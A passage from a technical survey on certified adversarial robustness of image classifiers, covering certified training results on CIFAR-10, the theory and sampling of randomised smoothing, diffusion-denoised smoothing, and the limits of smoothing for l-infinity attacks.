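Earlier researchers had clearly not tuned several methods well enough, especially the older ones. With better tuning, MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy at radius 2/255 shrinks from 7.3 points to 3.6. At 8/255, plain interval training, which dates from 2018, matches MTL-IBP's certified accuracy and is about three points behind in clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at the larger radius has stalled. The newer methods do have a real advantage at 2/255, where SABR is better for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP is slightly better for certified accuracy.

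Even these figures are probably too high. Kaulen and colleagues chose configurations by their results on the test images, as is usual in the field, to keep their numbers comparable with earlier ones. When they repeated the search at 2/255 with separate validation images, every method's front was worse. Choosing configurations on the test images also makes small gains hard to interpret, such as those Melis and colleagues report for their teacher-based method (65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255). Changing the architecture makes a larger difference at 8/255. SortNet, a Lipschitz network, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy there, with 54.84% clean accuracy, but it is far behind at 2/255, with 56.94% certified accuracy.

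Ordinary training exceeds 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so these certified networks make at least four times as many errors on unaltered pictures at 2/255, and about nine times as many at 8/255. Part of the lost accuracy comes from making a network resist attacks, whether or not it is certified. The adversarially trained teachers of Melis and colleagues, which have the same architecture as their certified students, reach 88.67% clean accuracy at 2/255 and 73.55% at 8/255. The students' clean accuracy is another 9 points lower at 2/255 and 20 points lower at 8/255.

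At 8/255 the student's accuracy under AutoAttack is 36.69%, less than a point above its certified accuracy, so a better verifier could add less than a point. The teacher is more accurate under attack, at 41.99%, but almost none of its predictions are certified. Certified training doesn't always reduce accuracy under attack. De Palma and colleagues found that at large radii on CIFAR-10, interval training of shallower networks with longer schedules gave better accuracy under attack than a strong form of adversarial training.

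### What the word "certified" covers

The name "certified training" is easy to misread, because the method certifies nothing about the training process. Each test photograph still needs its own proof, however low the training loss was. A training photograph with a verified loss of 0.1 has a certificate if that loss comes from sound bounds on the whole ball, but only until the next gradient step changes the weights. With SABR or MTL-IBP, a low loss usually doesn't certify even the training photograph.

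The verified loss accounts for changes to the pixels of each photograph when the network classifies it, but it also treats the labels and the selection of photographs as fixed. If someone had relabelled some of the cats as dogs before training, gradient descent would have produced different weights, and the verified loss on the altered data could have been just as low.

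## Randomised smoothing

Certified training and Lipschitz networks make proofs possible by restricting a network's weights, and the restrictions reduce accuracy. Randomised smoothing instead uses the network to classify many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most frequent answer. A theorem converts the frequency of that answer into a certified $\ell_2$ radius. The theorem needs no bounds on individual neurons, so it applies to networks of any size and design.

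### The smoothed classifier

Let $f$ be an ordinary network that returns a class, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ shifts each pixel value independently by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to assign to the noisy image. The certificate applies to $g$, but the base classifier $f$ may still have adversarial examples very close to $x$.

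The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On an ImageNet input, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a typical length of about 97, while the certified radii are mostly between 0.5 and 3. But the proof depends only on the noise in the direction of the attacker's change, and in any single direction its standard deviation is $\sigma$. If the attacker moves the picture by 0.1, the distribution of noisy copies moves by 0.4 standard deviations, so the old and new distributions still overlap heavily. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives as the main intuition that a small change to the input can't alter a distribution of inputs by much, even though it can alter the output of $f$ arbitrarily.

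### From differential privacy to a tight radius

The first guarantee of this kind came from research on privacy. Differential privacy limits how much the published results of a computation can reveal about any one record in a database. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated a picture as the database and its pixels as the records. If the noise is large enough for the size of the change, then for any set of outputs

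$$P_{\text{before}} \leq e^{\beta} P_{\text{after}} + \gamma,$$

and the same holds with "before" and "after" exchanged. More noise allows smaller values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely class on the original picture and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. After the change, the top class has a probability of at least $(p_A - \gamma)/e^{\beta}$, and no other class has more than $e^{\beta} p_B + \gamma$. The prediction therefore stays the same if

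$$p_A > e^{2\beta} p_B + (1 + e^{\beta})\gamma.$$

Lecuyer and colleagues averaged the network's scores instead of counting votes, but the argument is the same. They used this test to produce the first certified ImageNet classifier.

Their bound is loose, because it combines two general-purpose inequalities. Bai Li and three co-authors soon proved a better one with tools from information theory. In 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* gave the largest radius that $p_A$ and $p_B$ can justify:

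$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$, because 90% of draws are below 1.28. The theorem guarantees that $g(x + \delta) = g(x)$ for every change $\delta$ shorter than $R$. It also holds with a lower bound in place of $p_A$ and an upper bound in place of $p_B$. With $p_A = 0.9$, $p_B = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is about 0.20 by the privacy argument, 0.52 by the information-theoretic one and 0.64 by this formula.

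Since all the other classes together have probability $1 - p_A$, this is always a valid upper bound on $p_B$. Substituting it gives the one-sided form that most programs use:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The one-sided form requires $p_A$ to be above one half, and it gives a smaller radius than the full formula when several classes share the remaining votes. If $p_A = 0.7$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the full formula gives $0.90\sigma$ and the one-sided form gives $0.52\sigma$.

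### Why the theorem holds

If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the picture, the noisy copies come from a Gaussian distribution centred at $x + \delta$ instead of $x$. Let $S$ be the set of all inputs that $f$ assigns to the top class. Under the original distribution, $S$ has a probability of at least $p_A$. Since $f$ could be any function, $S$ could be any region that satisfies this bound. The proof requires the smallest probability that such a region can have under the new distribution.

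At each point $z$, the ratio of the new cloud's density to the old cloud's density is

$$\rho(z) = \exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Points with a low ratio contribute a lot of old probability and little new probability. The worst region $H$ therefore contains exactly the points with $\rho(z) \leq t$, where the cutoff $t$ is such that $H$ has old probability $p_A$. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, confirms that no other region is worse. Changing $H$ into some other region $S$ with old probability at least $p_A$ means adding points with ratios above $t$ and removing points with ratios of at most $t$, so

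$$P_{\text{new}}(S) - P_{\text{new}}(H) \;\geq\; t\,\big(P_{\text{old}}(S) - P_{\text{old}}(H)\big) \;\geq\; 0.$$

The ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. $H$ is therefore a half-space, which contains everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. In that direction the old cloud is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the boundary must lie at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$ for $H$ to have probability $p_A$. The new centre is closer to the boundary by $\|\delta\|$, which gives

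$$P_{\text{new}}(S) \;\geq\; \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

For the runner-up, the worst region contains the points with the highest ratios, and its new probability is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. The top class stays ahead as long as

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma} \;>\; \Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma},$$

and solving for $\|\delta\|$ gives the radius $R$. With $p_A = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the worst boundary is 0.64 away from the picture. A change of length 0.3 leaves the top class with at least 75% of the votes, and a change of length 0.64 could reduce it to 50%.

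After the theorem appeared, two groups showed that $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's smoothed probability has Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$ for any base classifier. The one-sided radius is therefore the margin $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ divided by the Lipschitz constant, as in Lipschitz networks, except that the constant comes from the noise instead of the network's layers.

### Why the two probabilities allow no larger radius

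The worst case in the proof is a possible base classifier, which returns the top class on one side of a flat boundary and the runner-up on the far side of a parallel one. Its probabilities are exactly $p_A$ and $p_B$, and its smoothed version switches class if the input moves more than $R$ straight towards the runner-up's side. Such a classifier exists for every direction, so nobody who knows only $p_A$ and $p_B$ can certify any change longer than $R$. For a linear two-class model, smoothing doesn't change the predictions, and the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

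For other networks the true radius can be much larger. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a one-dimensional input and $\sigma = 1$. The base classifier returns "minus" between about $-0.67$ and $0.67$ and "plus" everywhere else. "Minus" gets 49.6% of the votes at zero and fewer anywhere else. The smoothed classifier therefore returns "plus" everywhere and its true radius is infinite, but the certified radius at zero is only 0.01. A larger certificate would require more information about $f$ than the votes at one point.

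### Guess, sample, certify or abstain

No formula gives $p_A$ for a neural network, so a program has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent class as a guess. They then draw 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get this class. The copies must be fresh because the class may have come first partly by luck, and reusing the same copies would then inflate its count.

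The program turns the count into a lower bound on $p_A$ using the Clopper-Pearson method. If $k$ of the $n$ copies get the guessed class, the bound is the value of $p$ at which a count of $k$ or more would have probability exactly $\alpha$. The probability that $p_A$ is below this bound is at most $\alpha$. If the bound is above one half, the program returns the class and the one-sided radius, and otherwise it abstains. A wrong guess usually leads to an abstention, because the wrong class rarely gets more than half of the $n$ copies.

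With $\alpha = 0.001$, a lower bound of 0.9 requires about 90,300 matching votes out of 100,000. At $\sigma = 0.5$, this certifies the radius of 0.64 calculated above. If 903 out of 1,000 votes matched instead, the lower bound would be about 0.87 and the radius about 0.57. Using a hundredth of the samples reduces the radius by about an eighth in this case.

Samples matter more when the votes are nearly unanimous. Even if all $n$ copies get the same class, the lower bound is only $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the radius can't exceed

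$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

If all 100,000 samples give the same class and $\alpha = 0.001$, the lower confidence bound on that class's probability is 0.99993, so the largest possible radius is about $3.8\sigma$. The largest radius is $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 samples and only $4.8\sigma$ with ten million. Certified accuracy therefore falls abruptly to zero at some radius. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 100,000 samples, no image can be certified beyond a radius of about 0.95, however robust the smoothed classifier is.

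### The vote and the confidence level

The method involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The probability $p_A$ describes the noise and is part of the definition of $g$. If $p_A$ is at least 0.9, meaning that at least 90% of noisy copies get the label "cat", the theorem holds with certainty for every change within the radius. The 90% does not measure the certificate's reliability. Lecuyer and colleagues make the same point about their own bound, which contains the term $\gamma$ but has no chance of failure.

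The estimate of $p_A$ is the only step that can fail, and it fails with probability at most $\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 reduces the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify only slightly, from $3.8\sigma$ to $3.6\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues also give a formula that corrects the certified accuracy on a test set for these possible failures. If 49% of 500 images get correct certificates at $\alpha = 0.001$, the true share for these images is at least 48%, with 99.9% confidence.

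Classifying an image takes far fewer noisy copies than certifying it. The program compares the votes for the two leading classes and abstains if a fair coin could plausibly have produced the difference. With 100 copies and only two classes receiving votes, the winner needs at least 67 votes at $\alpha = 0.001$. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, Cohen and colleagues' program abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Its accuracy was 65%, 68% and 69% respectively.

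These abstentions give an attacker an opening. A change just inside the certified radius can't alter the class that $g$ assigns, but it may bring the vote so close to even that the program gives no answer. One remedy is to certify that the vote stays above a threshold $\tau$ higher than one half, for which the proof gives the radius

$$R_\tau = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big).$$

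In the example with $p_A = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the vote stays above 60% for changes up to 0.51, so 1,000 copies are almost always enough for an answer.

A low threshold can make sense when one kind of error is worse than the other. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify filters that flag unsafe combinations of text and image. Their filter keeps an input flagged as long as the smoothed probability of "unsafe" stays above a small $\tau$, which increases the certified radius for unsafe inputs but lets weaker evidence trigger a flag. They also show that separate certificates for the text and the image don't guarantee robustness when both change, because an attacker can defeat the filter while staying within each limit. Their proof orders pairs of noisy texts and images by a single likelihood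 ratio, as the Neyman-Pearson lemma requires. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies the same kind of argument to noise in the training labels.

### Training the base classifier on noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier $f$, but the radius is useful only if $f$ recognises noisy images. Ordinary networks do this badly because noisy images hardly resemble their training data. When Lecuyer and colleagues trained without noise, certified accuracy was close to zero.

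The simplest remedy is to add fresh noise to every training picture. Cohen and colleagues trained with the same $\sigma$ that they used for certification, and found that training with less noise than this did more harm than training with more. On ImageNet, their networks classified 67% of unaltered pictures correctly at $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 44% at $\sigma = 1$. At a radius of 0.5, the lowest noise level gave the best certified accuracy, 49%, and the highest gave 38%. But at a radius of 3, only the highest noise level gave a certified accuracy above zero, 12%.

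Later methods trained the network more directly for a large certified radius. SmoothAdv, for instance, trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 56%. Boosting averages several networks trained with noise to make the votes more consistent, and raised it to 57%.

### Removing the noise first

One can also put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, so that the base classifier becomes

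$$f(x + \eta) = f_{\text{clf}}\big(\text{denoise}(x + \eta)\big).$$

The theorem still applies when a denoiser is placed before the classifier, because the two together form one function. Salman and colleagues (2020) did this with denoisers they had trained for the purpose and reached a certified accuracy of 33% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced these denoisers with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Both the diffusion model and the classifier were publicly available, and neither needed further training.

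Diffusion models shrink the picture as they add noise. At step $s$ of the process, they work with

$$x_s = \sqrt{a_s}\,x + \sqrt{1 - a_s}\,\eta', \qquad \eta' \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $a_s$ falls towards zero as $s$ increases. Dividing by $\sqrt{a_s}$ gives the original picture plus noise with variance $(1 - a_s)/a_s$. To use the model for smoothing, one therefore finds the step at which this variance equals $\sigma^2$, multiplies the noisy picture by $\sqrt{a_s}$ and asks the model for its estimate of the clean picture. For noise of 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, this is the step where $a_s = 0.8$.

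The next table, in percentages, is based on the ImageNet results that Carlini and colleagues collected from the original papers, with their own in the last row. The ordinary accuracy is that of the model with the best result at radius 0.5. Most methods use different noise levels for different radii.

| Method | Year | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.5 | Certified, 2 | Certified, 3 |
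|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy bound | 2018 | 33.0 | 16.0 | – | – | – |
| Tight bound, noise training | 2019 | 67.0 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 2019 | 65.0 | 56.0 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 20.0 |
| Purpose-built denoiser | 2020 | 60.0 | 33.0 | 6.0 | – | – |
| Boosting | 2022 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 38.4 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 2022 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

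The diffusion denoiser improved the result at radius 0.5 by 14 points, but at radius 3 it did worse than several older methods. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when the noise is very strong, the denoiser generates content that wasn't in the original, so the denoised image may show an object from another class. Their comparison also favours the diffusion denoiser somewhat, because their classifier was trained on extra images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, a smaller classifier without extra data reached 55.7%, while the larger one reached 63.0%. After fine-tuning on denoised images, the smaller one reached 63.8%, so extra data isn't essential.

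Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise over many steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that a single step was better for classification. In the standard procedure, each step adds a little fresh noise, which destroys information about the original, and the model fills the gaps with details that look realistic but may be wrong. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also finds that the variance from additional steps lowers accuracy on ImageNet. The fresh noise seems to be the main problem, since a multi-step procedure without it beat the single step on CIFAR-10. At $\sigma = 1$, this procedure raised the larger classifier's accuracy on denoised pictures from 50.8% to 54.0%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy.

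Diffusion models probably beat the earlier denoisers because they train on a wide range of noise levels. On CIFAR-10 pictures with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, a classifier labelled 60.1% of pictures correctly when the denoiser had trained only at that level, and 72.3% when it had trained on the full range. Denoised pictures still differ somewhat from those the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reduces this mismatch by training the classifier on the denoiser's most harmful errors, which raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

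### A different noise level for each picture

Randomised smoothing uses the same noise level $\sigma$ for every picture, although some remain recognisable under much stronger noise than others. Choosing $\sigma$ separately for each picture would help, but a small change to the picture could then change $\sigma$, and the proof assumes that $\sigma$ stays the same. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the certificate remains valid if $\sigma$ is constant within the certified ball. They use a second smoothed network to choose $\sigma$, and certify its choice in the same way as any other prediction. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, certifying a picture took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1.

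The following table shows their ImageNet results in per cent. Multiscale is an earlier method that also adapts the noise. The results for fixed noise levels use the diffusion denoiser of Carlini and colleagues.

| Noise level | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1 | Certified, 1.5 | Certified, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed, 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
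| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

On ImageNet, Dual smoothing has higher certified accuracy than Multiscale at the three middle radii but lower at radius 2. A fixed noise level of 0.5 does better than both at the three middle radii, and its ordinary accuracy is within a percentage point of theirs. Adapting the noise therefore helps on ImageNet mainly when one classifier must also cover larger radii.

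Smoothing still certifies far more ImageNet pictures than deterministic methods do. At radius 1, the diffusion denoiser reached 54.3% certified accuracy in 2022, while the 2026 Lipschitz network LipNeXt, described earlier, reached 22.4%. But LipNeXt's certificate can't fail by chance and takes only one forward pass, whereas Carlini and colleagues ran both their models on 10,000 noisy copies of each picture.

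### Fewer samples

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 samples, and much recent work is on reducing this time. Some methods keep the guarantee, for example by drawing more samples for pictures where they make a difference, or by using confidence bounds that let the program stop sampling early. Methods that save more time usually weaken the guarantee.

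*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids nearly all of the forward passes. It approximates most of the network by a linear function around the picture and calculates how the noise would spread through that function to the class scores. It then uses the result to construct a distribution over class probabilities, and sampling from this distribution takes almost no compute. The method is up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, and it doesn't require training with noise.

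However, the Clopper-Pearson bound in this method uses samples from the approximation instead of votes from the network. The smoothing theorem requires a lower bound on the network's true $p_A$, and if the approximation overestimates $p_A$, drawing more samples doesn't correct the error. Lin and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, which is a reason for caution because, with 100,000 real votes, the usual lower bound is already within about half a percentage point of the true $p_A$. A much higher bound for the same network and noise would probably exceed the true value.

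In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) openly weaken the guarantee by replacing the certificate with a faster test, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They use a set of sample pictures to choose the threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of the time the test approves a picture whose prediction an attacker has changed. On ImageNet with a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of pictures with 2,000 forward passes each. The faster test approved 56.1% with 51 passes each, 50 of them to find the predicted class. Running the full certificate on every picture the faster test rejected raised the share to 72.4%, at an average of 829 passes.

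This 5% limits the average failure rate over pictures like those in the sample, whereas the $\alpha$ of ordinary smoothing limits the failure probability for each picture separately. The test of Zargarbashi and colleagues could therefore fail almost every time on a particular picture or class and still meet the 5% limit, so its approval is not a point-wise certificate.

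## Limits of randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies Euclidean radii for networks of any size, but researchers often study attacks that may change every pixel by a small amount, measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Against these attacks, a smoothing certificate guarantees only a small radius, which shrinks as images get larger. Stronger noise raises the largest radius that smoothing can certify, but also destroys information that the classifier needs.

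### From a Euclidean radius to a range for each pixel

If each of $d$ values changes by at most $r$, the Euclidean length of the change is at most $r\sqrt{d}$, which it reaches when every value changes by the full $r$. An $\ell_2$ certificate of radius $R$ therefore covers the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $R/\sqrt{d}$ and no larger one. For a CIFAR-10 image, $d = 3{,}072$ and $\sqrt{d} \approx 55.4$, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to about 2.3/255 per value. For an ImageNet input, $d = 150{,}528$ and $\sqrt{d} \approx 388$, so a radius of 1 covers changes of only about 0.66/255 per value, less than one brightness step.

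The same calculation works for the norms in between, $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$ with $p$ above 2. The radius becomes

$$r_p = R\, d^{\,1/p - 1/2}.$$

The exponent is zero for $p = 2$ and falls to $-1/2$ for $\ell_\infty$.

To cover every $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 8/255, a certificate needs an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Since 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most $3.8\sigma$, the ImageNet radius would need a noise level $\sigma$ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

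On CIFAR-10, smoothing still does well for very small changes. Without fine-tuning, the larger diffusion-denoised classifier of Carlini and colleagues certifies 63.0% of images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, which is close to the best results of certified training at 2/255. Smoothing looks worse at 8/255. Sun, Mao and colleagues compared several smoothing methods without diffusion models in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024). The best of these certified 23.1% of images at radius 1.75, while plain interval training reaches about 35% at 8/255.

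### Why other noise distributions do not help much

Gaussian noise suits a round ball better than the $\ell_\infty$ cube, but in 2020 three groups proved, each under different assumptions, that noise of another shape can't improve the dependence on $d$ for the cube.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise that is independent across pixels, with the same symmetric distribution and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each. Their worst-case base classifier just adds up all the pixel values. It returns the top class if the sum is below one cutoff and the runner-up if it is above another. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who raises every pixel by $r$ raises the sum by $rd$, so an $r$ of the order of $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$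 is enough to change the prediction. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable strays far from its mean, turns this into

$$r_\infty \;\leq\; \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - p_A}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right),$$

where $p_A$ (at least one half) and $p_B$ are again the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up. For $p_A = 0.9$, $p_B = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, no such noise can certify more than 5.1/255 per value on CIFAR-10, and Gaussian noise already certifies 2.9/255.

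The bound is looser when the votes are nearly unanimous, but Kumar and colleagues proved a tighter one for a family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. Uniform noise fills a cube, the same shape as the $\ell_\infty$ ball, but it does much worse than Gaussian noise. If each pixel's noise lies between $-b$ and $b$, the $\ell_\infty$ radius is always below $2b/d$, because a cube shifted slightly along every axis hardly overlaps the original. At $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, this limit is less than 0.15/255.

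Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed the noise to be correlated between pixels, but required one distribution that works for all inputs and all base classifiers. If an allowed change to the input shifted the distribution of noisy copies so far that it hardly overlapped the original one, some base classifier could tell the two apart and change its answer. The noise must therefore be spread out along every direction in which the attacker can move far. The $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $r$ has corners at distance $r\sqrt{d}$ from its centre, and at least $d/2$ of these long directions can be chosen at right angles to one another, though they are slightly shorter if $d$ is not a power of two. To spread the noise along all of them, its variance in at least 99% of the pixels must grow in proportion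 to $d$. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing the Gaussian radius by $\sqrt{d}$ is close to the best that smoothing can do.

The broadest result is by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. They let the noise distribution vary arbitrarily from one input to the next and impose two requirements:

- If a class gets at least $1/2 + s$ of the votes at $x$, it keeps at least half of them everywhere within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, whatever the base classifier.
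- For any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier has vote shares that differ by at least a fixed amount $\ell$.

If $s/\ell$ is below some constant, then $\epsilon$ can be at most of the order of $d^{1/p - 1/2}$ for $p$ above 2. The first requirement keeps the noise distributions of nearby pictures close together, and the second keeps those of distant pictures apart, so distances between distributions must roughly follow distances between pictures. In $\ell_\infty$, changing all $d$ pixels by one unit, each up or down at random, moves a picture no further than changing a single pixel by one unit. Between probability distributions, $d$ such steps typically lead at least about $\sqrt{d}$ times as far as one. Matching the two kinds of distance therefore requires distorting them by a factor of at least about $\sqrt{d}$.

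For $\ell_\infty$, the second requirement is stricter than Yang and colleagues suggest when they call it very mild. Two pictures that differ in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at distance 1, so the noise has to leave that pixel detectable, even though a classifier of photographs can usually ignore it.

Cohen and colleagues had earlier argued that larger pictures might tolerate more noise, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. A picture with four times as many pixels should therefore remain recognisable at twice the $\sigma$, which would keep $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$, and with it the $\ell_\infty$ radius, the same. Kumar and colleagues found support for this in CIFAR-10 pictures at widths of 8, 16 and 32 pixels. With $\sigma$ fixed, the larger versions had larger $\ell_\infty$ radii, because the networks recognised them better under noise. But real datasets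 with larger pictures usually also involve harder tasks. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.25$, the typical $\ell_2$ radius hardly rose, so the $\ell_\infty$ radius fell almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

None of this makes the $\ell_2$ radius itself shrink. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes an upper bound on that radius as diminishing with $d$, because it contains the factor $5/\sqrt{d}$. But the bound multiplies this factor by a typical length of the noise, about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for Gaussian noise, so it stays near $5\sigma$.

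### What stronger noise destroys

Even in the $\ell_2$ norm, increasing $\sigma$ eventually stops helping. Suppose a base classifier assigns class A to the inside of a disk of radius 1 in the plane and class B to everything else. At the centre, class A receives a share of the votes equal to

$$p_A = 1 - e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$, almost all noisy copies stay inside the disk, and the certified radius is 0.85, close to the true distance of 1. With $\sigma = 0.6$, the radius is only 0.41. Above $\sigma = 0.85$, most noisy copies fall outside the disk even when the input is at the centre, so the smoothed classifier never returns class A. Very weak noise also gives a small radius, because with 100,000 samples the certified radius cannot exceed $3.8\sigma$, which is 0.38 at $\sigma = 0.1$.

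Compact regions vanish at lower noise levels in higher dimensions because a typical noise vector is longer. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, calculated that a ball of radius 1 vanishes at $\sigma = 0.651$ in three dimensions and at 0.141 in fifty. The same calculation gives about 0.018 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions. Networks work on CIFAR-10 at much higher noise levels, so their decision regions can't be small balls. Mohapatra and colleagues also show that if a class's region fits inside the smallest ball containing all valid images, no input can be certified for that class once $\sigma$ reaches 0.71. A network that certifies many classes at $\sigma = 1$ must therefore have regions that extend well beyond valid pixel values.

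Unbounded regions can shrink too. If class A occupies a quarter of the plane, it gets 25% of the votes at the corner, and the smoothed boundary moves $0.77\sigma$ into the region along the diagonal. For two classes, Mohapatra and colleagues prove that any region that lies on one side of a straight boundary without filling that side shrinks under strong enough noise.

Some classes lose much more than others. The next table gives Mohapatra and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 networks that they trained and certified at the same noise level. The first average radius counts misclassified pictures as zero, and the second leaves them out.

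| $\sigma$ | Average radius, all pictures | Average radius, correct only | Accuracy on worst class (%) | Accuracy on best class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 67.8 | 93.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 55.4 | 89.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 42.4 | 81.9 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 20.8 | 72.8 |
| 2.00 | 0.38 | 1.40 | 5.4 | 53.2 |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 1.2 | 41.0 |

The average certified radius over correctly classified pictures keeps rising even as the network almost stops recognising some classes. At $\sigma = 1$, one network recognised only 22% of cats but 68% of ships.

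Training on noisy pictures partly offsets the shrinking. Without it, more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy at $\sigma = 0.5$. Using 10 or 25 noisy copies of each training picture per step instead of one narrowed the gap between classes somewhat. Using 50 copies widened it, and accuracy on the worst class fell to zero at $\sigma = 0.5$.

### Why the average certified radius misleads

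The average certified radius, the first average in the table, has been a common score for smoothing methods. Sun and colleagues reviewed ten papers that each adapted the model and claimed the best results to date. Eight reported this average, and seven based their claim on it without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

Sun and colleagues show that a useless classifier can get an arbitrarily high score. A classifier that always returns the same class wins every vote, so the only limit on its certified radius is the number of samples $n$. If it is right on half of a balanced two-class test set, its average certified radius is

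$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big),$$

which grows without limit as $n$ increases. They compare it with a classifier that gets 90% of the votes for the correct class on every picture. At $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the constant classifier scores 0.565 and the good one 0.544 with 50 samples. With 100 samples the good one leads by 0.756 to 0.750, and with 200 it is behind again, by 0.909 to 0.913. It never recovers the lead. With the usual 100,000 samples, the scores are about 1.3 for the good classifier and 1.9 for the constant one.

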